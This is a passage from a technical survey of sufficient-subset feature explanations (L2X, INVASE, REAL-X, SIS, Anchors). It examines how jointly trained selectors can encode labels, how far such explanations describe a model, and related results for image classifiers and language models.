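The predictor trained with L2X identified the digit almost perfectly from the one pixel L2X selected, but EVAL-X did little better than guessing from the same pixel. Tuning $k$ makes this worse, because a user who wants the smallest $k$ with good accuracy will choose $k = 1$, where L2X depends most on encoding. The cause of INVASE's drop in accuracy is less clear. The paper attributes it partly to poor training, since INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit.

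The 11.4 per cent figure is probably an imprecise measure of what one pixel reveals, because EVAL-X had practically no training on single pixels. Its training kept each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, which almost always leaves between 350 and 434 of them. Still, the value of one pixel, often part of the black background, could not identify ten digits with 96 per cent accuracy.

One can check EVAL-X directly when inputs have few features. For synthetic data with 11 features, the researchers trained a separate model on each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X scored slightly lower than these models, by at most 0.027 in area under the ROC curve, which measures how well predictions separate two classes.

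They also tested the methods on chest X-rays, half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was right 75.0 per cent of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0 per cent of the time on L2X's selections and 52.3 per cent on INVASE's. Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, compared with 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

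### Features that determine which other features matter

Encoding can also hide one relevant feature while the others remain visible. In patients with chest pain, for example, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan useful for predicting death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. If a selector returns the scan when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, its choice reveals the troponin result, so it can omit troponin without making the predictor less accurate.

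*Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that a size penalty favors this omission when each branch of a decision process uses a different set of features. In the synthetic tests of INVASE, the sign of feature 11 determines the branch, and so which formula generates the label. INVASE selected this feature for only 41, 47 and 38 per cent of inputs on the three tasks, whereas REAL-X always selected it. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. On the first task they made up 10.7 per cent of its selections, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

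In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove a more general result that does not require different feature sets. It applies whenever the output depends only on which of several ranges a feature falls in. The selector can omit the feature whenever its value is in one of those ranges, and the predictor can treat the missing value as a sign of that range. The selector can therefore omit the feature at least as often as its value falls in the most common range, without losing accuracy.

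Feature 11 is negative half the time, so this strategy would select it for 50 per cent of inputs. Over 20 runs of each task, INVASE selected it about 51 per cent of the time and L2X about 58 per cent. Ellinson and colleagues then added feature 11 to every INVASE subset that lacked it. This raised the share of relevant features found from 83–90 per cent, depending on the task, to at least 99.8 per cent on every task, so feature 11 accounted for nearly all of INVASE's misses.

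The theorem shows only that such a strategy exists. Training may not find it, and may instead find one that omits the feature more often. When the features were slightly correlated, INVASE selected feature 11 for only 6 per cent of inputs, although each task was run only once.

### Filling in the unselected features

Another remedy is to make it harder for the predictor to detect which features are missing. Senetaire and colleagues treat unselected features as missing data. Let $z$ be a selection and $\tilde{x}$ the instance with its unselected features filled in. The prediction then averages over possible selections and fillings:

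$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \mid x, z}\left[p(y \mid \tilde{x})\right].$$

In this framework, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X replace the unselected features with zeros. Senetaire and colleagues instead recommend multiple imputation, which draws several plausible sets of values for those features given the selected ones. They report that this led to more reasonable selections on datasets where the relevant features are known.

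Hide&Seek uses a simpler kind of random filling. For each feature, the selector outputs a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from that feature's values in the data. Because the weights are continuous, both networks can train by ordinary gradient steps. On the tasks with feature 11, Hide&Seek selected that feature for every input in its median run. Training and explaining together took about five seconds, compared with 79 minutes for INVASE.

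Ellinson and colleagues argue that encoding would be impossible if the weights were all 0 or 1 and the replacements came from the correct distribution given the selected values, because the predictor could not distinguish such an input from an ordinary one. But they treat the selection as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after receiving the values.

Random filling weakens encoding but does not rule it out while the two networks train together. Suppose one feature is a coin flip that has nothing to do with the label. For instances labelled yes, the selector keeps the coin's value if it is heads and has it redrawn if it is tails. For instances labelled no, it keeps tails and has heads redrawn. The predictor then receives heads for 75 per cent of yes instances and 25 per cent of no instances. If the two labels are equally common, heads and tails are still equally common overall, so the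 input looks normal, but the coin now predicts the label with 75 per cent accuracy. The experiments with feature 11 showed no sign of encoding in Hide&Seek.

### A definition and a score

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that does not depend on how the selector was trained. Let $E_S$ equal 1 if the method selects the subset $S$ for an instance, and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for some subsets it returns with positive probability, the label still depends on $E_S$ when the values are known:

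$$Y \not\perp E_S \mid X_S = x_S.$$

In other words, knowing that the method selected these features makes the label easier to predict than knowing only their values.

By this definition, even an ideal L2X encodes when $k$ is too small. In the six-feature example at $k = 1$, it selects switch 2 for instance A, in which all the switches are on. Switch 2 being on makes a yes 78 per cent likely. But when switch 2 is on and the output is no, L2X always selects a switch that is off, because that is better evidence for a no. A user who knows this can be certain from the selection that the output is yes. At $k = 2$, L2X returns {1,2} or {2,3} for A. The values of either pair already guarantee a yes, so the choice of pair adds no information about the output. A subset that is sufficient under the strict test can never encode the model's output.

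A predictor trained on random subsets is only a partial remedy. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode the answer in its choice of features. But a limit on subset size can make that score unattainable, and the highest-scoring explanation within the limit may then encode the answer.

They show this with three coin flips $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 1, and $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 0. If only one feature can be selected, selecting $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0 gives an average log-probability of −0.44. Always selecting $a$ gives −0.61, and always selecting $c$ gives −0.69. The best-scoring method therefore never selects $c$, even though $c$ determines which feature is selected.

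REAL-X did much the same when limited to one feature, following the encoding pattern on at least 80 per cent of inputs in simulations of this kind. The researchers also built images from four patches, in which a colour patch determined whether the upper or lower animal picture set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X followed the pattern on every image. Ellinson and colleagues describe REAL-X as free of leakage, but in their tests it could select as many features as it needed. The two findings are compatible because the size limit forces REAL-X to leave out a relevant feature.

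To detect such cases, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the average mutual information between the label and $E_S$ once the selected values are known:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\ \mathbb{E}\left[I(E_S; Y \mid X_S = x_S)\right].$$

For large enough $\alpha$, any non-encoding explanation scores higher than an encoding one. The experiments used $\alpha = 20$. The table gives results for the animal images.

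| Patches selected | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the picture that sets the label | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the picture that sets the label | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X scores the third method above the second, although the third hides the role of colour. STRIPE-X reverses the order, but it works better as a test for encoding than as a measure of usefulness. A method that always selected an irrelevant patch would score about −0.69, because it doesn't encode, and so would rank above one that finds the right picture but omits the colour.

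### Testing subsets on the original model

The strongest defence of L2X is that Chen and colleagues used the original model to measure its 90.8 per cent agreement on film reviews. That model was trained before the selector, so it could not have learned a code from the selector. The people who judged the sentiment from the selected words had not learned one either. Most of the ten-word subsets in that experiment therefore probably conveyed the sentiment. Encoding is a risk of joint training that users can check for, and it does not make every L2X explanation worthless.

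SIS and Anchors include such a check in their search, but the definition by Puli and colleagues still covers them because it applies to any method that chooses features after examining the whole input. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to predict the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review had one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Anchors can also leave out features that determine its selection when the required precision is low. At $\tau = 0.75$, it returns switch 2 alone for instance A, and does so only for inputs with the output yes. But it computes the precision of 0.78 from all inputs with switch 2 on,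 so the choice of rule does not inflate it.

Evaluating subsets with the original model has a different weakness. The model never trained on masked or spliced inputs, so it might reject a subset that carries the relevant information or accept one that does not.

Puli and colleagues give an example of the second error with a badly trained evaluator that always outputs yes when given only one noise feature and no when given only another. A selector that picks the first feature for every yes and the second for every no gets a perfect score. An original model can have the same fault on masked inputs. If it outputs yes when every word of a review is masked except "the" in first position, then "the" passes the SIS test for any positive review that begins with it, even though no selector and predictor were trained together.

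Training EVAL-X on the original model's outputs for ordinary inputs, instead of on the true labels, avoids querying that model on unnatural inputs. EVAL-X then estimates how often the model gives the same output among real inputs that share the selected values. This is the precision that Anchors measures when its perturbed inputs are drawn from the data. But the estimate comes from a second network, which can be wrong about small subsets that were rare in its training.

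## How much of a model these explanations describe

Even when a test on the original model shows that a subset is sufficient, the subset may describe very little of that model. A user may want to know every sufficient reason for one prediction, what would change that prediction, or how the model behaves on other inputs. An explanation can be complete in one sense but not in another. For example, an SIS-collection that is complete by Carter and colleagues' definition can still leave out sufficient reasons.

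In instance A of the six-feature example, all the switches are on. The table shows what a user would learn about this instance from an ideal version of each method.

| Method | Subsets returned | Output after masking them | Other inputs the user learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, $k = 2$ | {1,2} or {2,3} | still yes | none |
| INVASE, $\lambda = 0.1$ | {1,2} or {2,3} | still yes | none |
| SIS | {4,5,6} and one of the pairs | no | none |
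| Anchors, $\tau = 0.95$ | {1,2} or {2,3} | still yes | the 16 of 64 that satisfy the rule |

No method returns all three reasons. Only the SIS-collection shows a way to change the output, and it masks five switches when masking two would be enough.

A sufficient subset contains some information about what would change a prediction. Under the strict test, any change that overturns the prediction must alter at least one of the subset's values. For example, an author whose paper was rejected for its length and small font has to fix at least one of the two. But that may not be enough, because the paper could have other faults that also guarantee rejection.

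Covert and colleagues link explanations based on removing features to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where one factor and the effect are both absent. A sufficiency test instead removes everything outside the subset and checks whether the effect remains. If it does, the removed features were unnecessary, but the remaining ones may not be necessary either.

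Only Anchors reports what the model predicts on other inputs, by giving a rule's precision and coverage. The predictors in L2X and INVASE could in principle provide the precision. An ideal predictor that receives only "switch 2 is on" assigns "yes" a probability of 25/32, the precision of the corresponding rule. But neither method includes this number in its explanation, and encoding can inflate it.

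### From "enough" to "how the model decides"

If some features were enough when the others were masked, it does not follow that the model used those features on the full input, that it did not use the others, or that it makes predictions for similar inputs in the same way.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, examine hypothetical sentiment models with rules simple enough to read. One scores a beer's taste by linking each sentiment word to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer, such as "tastes" or "smell". In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", it links the first "amazing" to taste and the second to smell. But "tastes" and the second "amazing" also form a minimal sufficient subset, because masking "smell" makes "tastes" the nearest remaining aspect word. Masking therefore creates a reason for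 the score that the model did not use on the full review.

The problem remains even if masking has no such side effects. One program for the six-feature model could check switches 1 and 2 first and output yes as soon as it finds both on. Another could start with switches 4, 5 and 6. The two programs use different switches on instance A but give the same output on all 64 inputs. All four methods use only inputs and outputs, so none can show which program is running.

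Requiring a subset to be minimal does not help. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) claims that minimality "identifies the inputs the model actually relies on", but it only excludes features that are unnecessary within the subset. A has three minimal subsets, and masking any one of them leaves the output unchanged.

A model may also have used features outside the subset. Another of Camburu's models adds up the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the total is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, although the model also used smell and taste, which cancelled out. The Shapley values are 0.52 for "amazing", 0.40 for "good", −0.23 for "bad", 0.15 for "smell", 0.12 for "appearance" and 0.03 for "taste". These values show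 that other words had an effect, but not that "good smell" and "bad taste" cancelled exactly. They also give "smell" five times as much credit as "taste", although the model treats the aspects equally.

Camburu and colleagues suggest that a user with both explanations could infer the cancellation. This is a reasonable guess, but a model in which nothing cancels on this review could produce much the same explanations. For example, a model could return 1 whenever the appearance is amazing and add up the other aspects only when it is not. It would have the same minimal subset, a positive Shapley value for "good" and a negative one for "bad".

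A sufficient subset and Shapley values can explain the same prediction differently and both be right. Suppose a model gives a film review a score of 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. The sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, since "nice" has no effect while both of those words are present. But "nice" has a much higher Shapley value (0.37) than "very" (0.12), because "nice" would keep the score at 0.7 if "good" were missing, while "very" adds nothing by itself. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the subset a *pointwise* explanation and the Shapley values a *neighbourhood* explanation. The two types agree on the synthetic datasets used to compare L2X and INVASE with Shapley methods, so the difference did not show up in those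 comparisons.

In other cases, the subset is clearly better than Shapley values. For a model that scores only smell, the subset for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" is correctly {"peculiar", "smell"}. But the Shapley value of "tastes" (0.26) is twice as large in magnitude as that of "peculiar" (−0.13), because masking "tastes" makes the model link "horrible" to smell. These invented models show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

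### Choosing anchors that cover a dataset

Collecting explanations for many inputs can help show how a model treats inputs other than the one being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues compute an anchor for each instance in a validation set, then choose a fixed number of anchors, aiming to cover as many instances as possible. They start with the broadest anchor and repeatedly add the one that covers the most instances not yet covered. This greedy method is guaranteed to cover at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, as many instances as the best set of the same size. The guarantee holds because an anchor never adds more coverage to a collection than to a part of that collection.

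For the boosted-tree model of rearrests, a single anchor covered 4.8 per cent of the test set on average, and ten chosen anchors together covered about 50 per cent. Ten average anchors could cover at most 48 per cent, even without overlap, so the chosen anchors were probably broader than average and overlapped little. At the same precision, they covered more than LIME explanations chosen in a similar way. When the explanations were picked at random, neither method was clearly better.

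In the six-feature example with $\tau = 0.95$, two chosen rules cover half of the 64 inputs, four cover three quarters, and nine cover all. The nine include {4,5,6}, which Anchors never returns for instance A but does return for B, where only those three switches are on. A collection of anchors can therefore describe a whole model even if each anchor omits alternatives.

But each new rule adds less coverage than the one before. In this example, the last two rules cover only three inputs between them. The procedure selects narrow rules last, and these often apply to rare labels or to predictions near a decision boundary. A user who stops at ten rules may therefore know least about the inputs the model is most likely to get wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the anchors they show are not exhaustive.

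A few rules can still reveal a serious problem. One anchor for the rearrest model predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair, because race and gender feature prominently in such rules. An anchor can contain a feature that the model ignores, so changing only the race in each record would be a useful check on whether the model uses it. Ten rules that did not mention race would be much weaker evidence that the model was fair, because they would leave half of the people uncovered.

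Even one broad anchor can be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. For the question "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked about a floor or a toenail.

### What users could predict from an anchor

In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 26 students with some training in machine learning predict a model's behaviour. For the income and rearrest datasets, the students saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each of these three steps, they predicted the model's output on ten new instances. They saw anchors for one dataset and LIME explanations for the other. A similar test used questions about two pictures, with one explanation for each. The students were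 told to answer only if very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

Each cell lists, in order, precision (the percentage of answers that were correct), perceived coverage (the percentage of cases answered) and average seconds per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 / 29.8 | 83.1 / 63.5 / 35.7 | 61.5 / 39.8 / 18.7 | 68.4 / 30.8 / 13.9 |
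| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 / 28.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 57.5 / 71.5 / 8.6 | 76.3 / 54.2 / 11.1 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 / 13.0 | 97.8 / 24.6 / 14.4 | 93.0 / 31.9 / 5.4 | 98.9 / 27.3 / 3.7 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 / 37.8 | 72.9 / 63.1 / 24.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 / 10.5 | 95.8 / 45.4 / 19.2 | not tested | not tested |

Students who saw anchors answered faster in every comparison and usually made fewer mistakes, mainly because they knew when not to answer. After seeing one explanation on the income data, LIME users gave wrong answers in about 28 per cent of all cases, while anchor users gave none. Twenty-one of the 26 students preferred anchors.

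Anchors did not always have the advantage. After two explanations on the income data, both groups were wrong in about 8 per cent of all cases, but LIME users were right in about 71 per cent and anchor users in 54 per cent. On the rearrest data, users who saw one LIME explanation had the same precision as those who saw one anchor, and more than twice the coverage.

The study cannot show that the students understood the whole model. After one anchor, they declined to answer in at least 57 per cent of cases, and those cases did not count towards precision. Someone who knew only the rule {1,2} in the six-feature example could answer for 16 inputs and be right every time without knowing that {4,5,6} also produces a yes. The students also did not have to name alternative reasons for a prediction or work out how to change it.

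### Clustering SIS subsets

SIS has no equivalent of coverage, so Carter and colleagues looked for patterns in its subsets. They collected subsets from many inputs for which the model made the same decision and grouped similar ones with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that needs only the distance between each pair of items. For DNA, the distance was the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another. For reviews, it depended on how many words two subsets shared, and for digits, it depended on how far apart their pixels were.

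The clusters were often easy to interpret. For one DNA-binding protein, the subsets formed two clusters that matched different parts of its known binding pattern. One cluster for the handwritten digit 4 consisted of parallel slanted lines, which do not occur in other digits. For positive aroma ratings of beer, one cluster contained fruit words such as "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple", and another contained "creme brulee".

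Pooling subsets from many inputs can also recover reasons that the collection for a single input omits. In the six-feature example, the SIS-collections for the 29 inputs with the output yes together contain {1,2}, {2,3} and {4,5,6}. Because the model is monotone, these three subsets determine its output on every input. Real clusters are less complete, because they cover only predictions that pass the threshold and DBSCAN assigns some subsets to no cluster. A cluster also has no stated precision, so finding "mango" in a new review does not guarantee a high score.

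Carter and colleagues then compared networks that were about equally accurate. On beer aroma, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.76 for an LSTM and 0.74 for a convolutional network. Yet the words that were enough for one network to reach its decision were usually not enough for the other to reach the same one. General praise such as "delicious" and "very nice" formed clusters that came only from the convolutional network, which suggests it was worse at distinguishing praise for the aroma from praise for other aspects.

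The result was similar for digits. A convolutional network with 99.1 per cent accuracy responded to short connected strokes, while a simpler network with 98.3 per cent accuracy responded to pixels spread across the digit. A sufficient subset therefore describes one trained network, not necessarily what is important for the task. Part of the difference may come from the masking, since two networks can react differently to the same unnatural input.

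### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues (2020) use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where an image classifier is highly confident in a class because of parts of the image that mean nothing to people. Using SIS on CIFAR-10, they found that networks could reach 99 per cent confidence with less than 5 per cent of an image on average. Four people shown 5 per cent of the pixels named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 94 per cent for full images.

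The subsets for larger ImageNet photographs also often missed the main object. The pixels for a pizza were mostly on the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. On average, the network needed 9 per cent of a picture to reach 90 per cent confidence.

Bassan and colleagues object that results from SIS and similar methods reveal more about masking than about the networks, since a network trained on ordinary photographs was not trained on images that are 95 per cent blank. They note that masking is more natural for language models whose pre-training already used a special token for missing words.

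Carter and colleagues responded by training new networks on only the selected pixels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three types of network on CIFAR-10. "Selected" means the 5 per cent of pixels that BackSelect masked last.

| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| full | selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
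| full | random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The new networks were about as accurate on the selected pixels as ordinary networks are on full images. This also worked when one type of network selected the pixels and another type learned from them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, and that the high confidence is not only due to peculiarities of the original networks.

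This conclusion is too strong. BackSelect used the whole image to choose pixels that supported the original network's predicted class, so the positions of those pixels alone may reveal the class to a new network. Random pixels avoid this problem and still allow 50 per cent accuracy, far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. The pixel values therefore carry some information about the class, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the values of the selected pixels. Testing the selected pixels on a network trained on random ones, as in EVAL-X, would be more informative.

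A ResNet18 network classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8 per cent on them. Carter and colleagues infer that a network can learn many different patterns that work equally well on this dataset. Each network may also respond to mostly blank images in its own odd way.

The networks' mistakes are better evidence that the subsets are related to behaviour on ordinary images. SIS subsets were consistently smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident when they were wrong. Lower confidence alone should have made the subsets larger, because the networks would have needed more pixels to reach the same threshold.

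Carter and colleagues also reduced the problem by randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. The SIS subsets became larger, and ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, rose from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent. Its accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 points. The larger subsets may be partly due to training on images with missing pixels, but the higher accuracy on corrupted images is a real improvement.

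### Sufficient subsets and language models

Li and colleagues report overinterpretation in GPT, BERT and XLNet, three early pre-trained language models. They used SIS and also trained models on text with 15, 40 or 80 per cent of it masked. People could no longer understand the text with 40 per cent masked, but BERT kept more than 90 per cent of its performance on software-engineering tasks with 80 per cent masked. Masking whole words instead of fragments reduced overinterpretation, as did combining several models.

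More recent work uses parts of the input to study particular behaviours. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces false statements by language models to subsequences of the prompt. A subsequence is what remains after deleting some tokens (words or word fragments) and keeping the rest in order. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to predict whether removing certain tokens, such as a hint, would change another model's answer, and what the new answer would be. These explanations describe what would change a prediction more directly than a sufficient subset does, but each covers only one removal.

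*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies the idea to components inside a language model. It searches for the smallest set that reproduces a prediction when all the other components at that position in the text are set to zero. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two components, or about three in a million, were enough. Because the components are internal, such a test could in principle distinguish two models that always give the same outputs. But zeroing nearly all the components is an extreme form of masking, and the full model may use many others. The search also stops after a limited number of rounds and gives no size if it fails, so the reported sizes cover only the cases where it succeeded.

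In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use language models to find sufficient subsets for another system's decisions. The system is a set of nine rules that allows or blocks requests by AI agents, such as a request to send a file to an outside address. Each request has ten features, and there are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute every minimal sufficient subset under the strict test. The language models saw one request and its outcome but not the rules. They had 30 turns to try altered requests or ask whether a proposed subset was sufficient.

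The table shows how often three models returned a minimal sufficient subset in 120 cases, with and without an extra instruction to remove unneeded features.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 51% |

The models often included one feature too many, which is why the instruction helped. Sonnet scored low mostly because formatting errors left 55 of the 120 cases without an answer. When it did answer, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. A simple algorithm that tries dropping each feature in turn always finds a minimal subset in ten checks.

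The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 2,000 worked examples of this algorithm. It then returned a minimal subset in 92 per cent of 64 test cases. On three sets of rules absent from its training, 94 per cent of its subsets were sufficient, but only 48 per cent were minimal. Haiku, with the extra instruction, was right in all 47 of those cases. Qwen3-4B had learned to make about as many checks as the original rules required, which did not transfer well to rules with different numbers of features.

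Under this scoring, any one minimal subset counts as correct. But 52 per cent of the possible requests have more than one, and for those requests even a model with a perfect score would leave out at least one sufficient reason.
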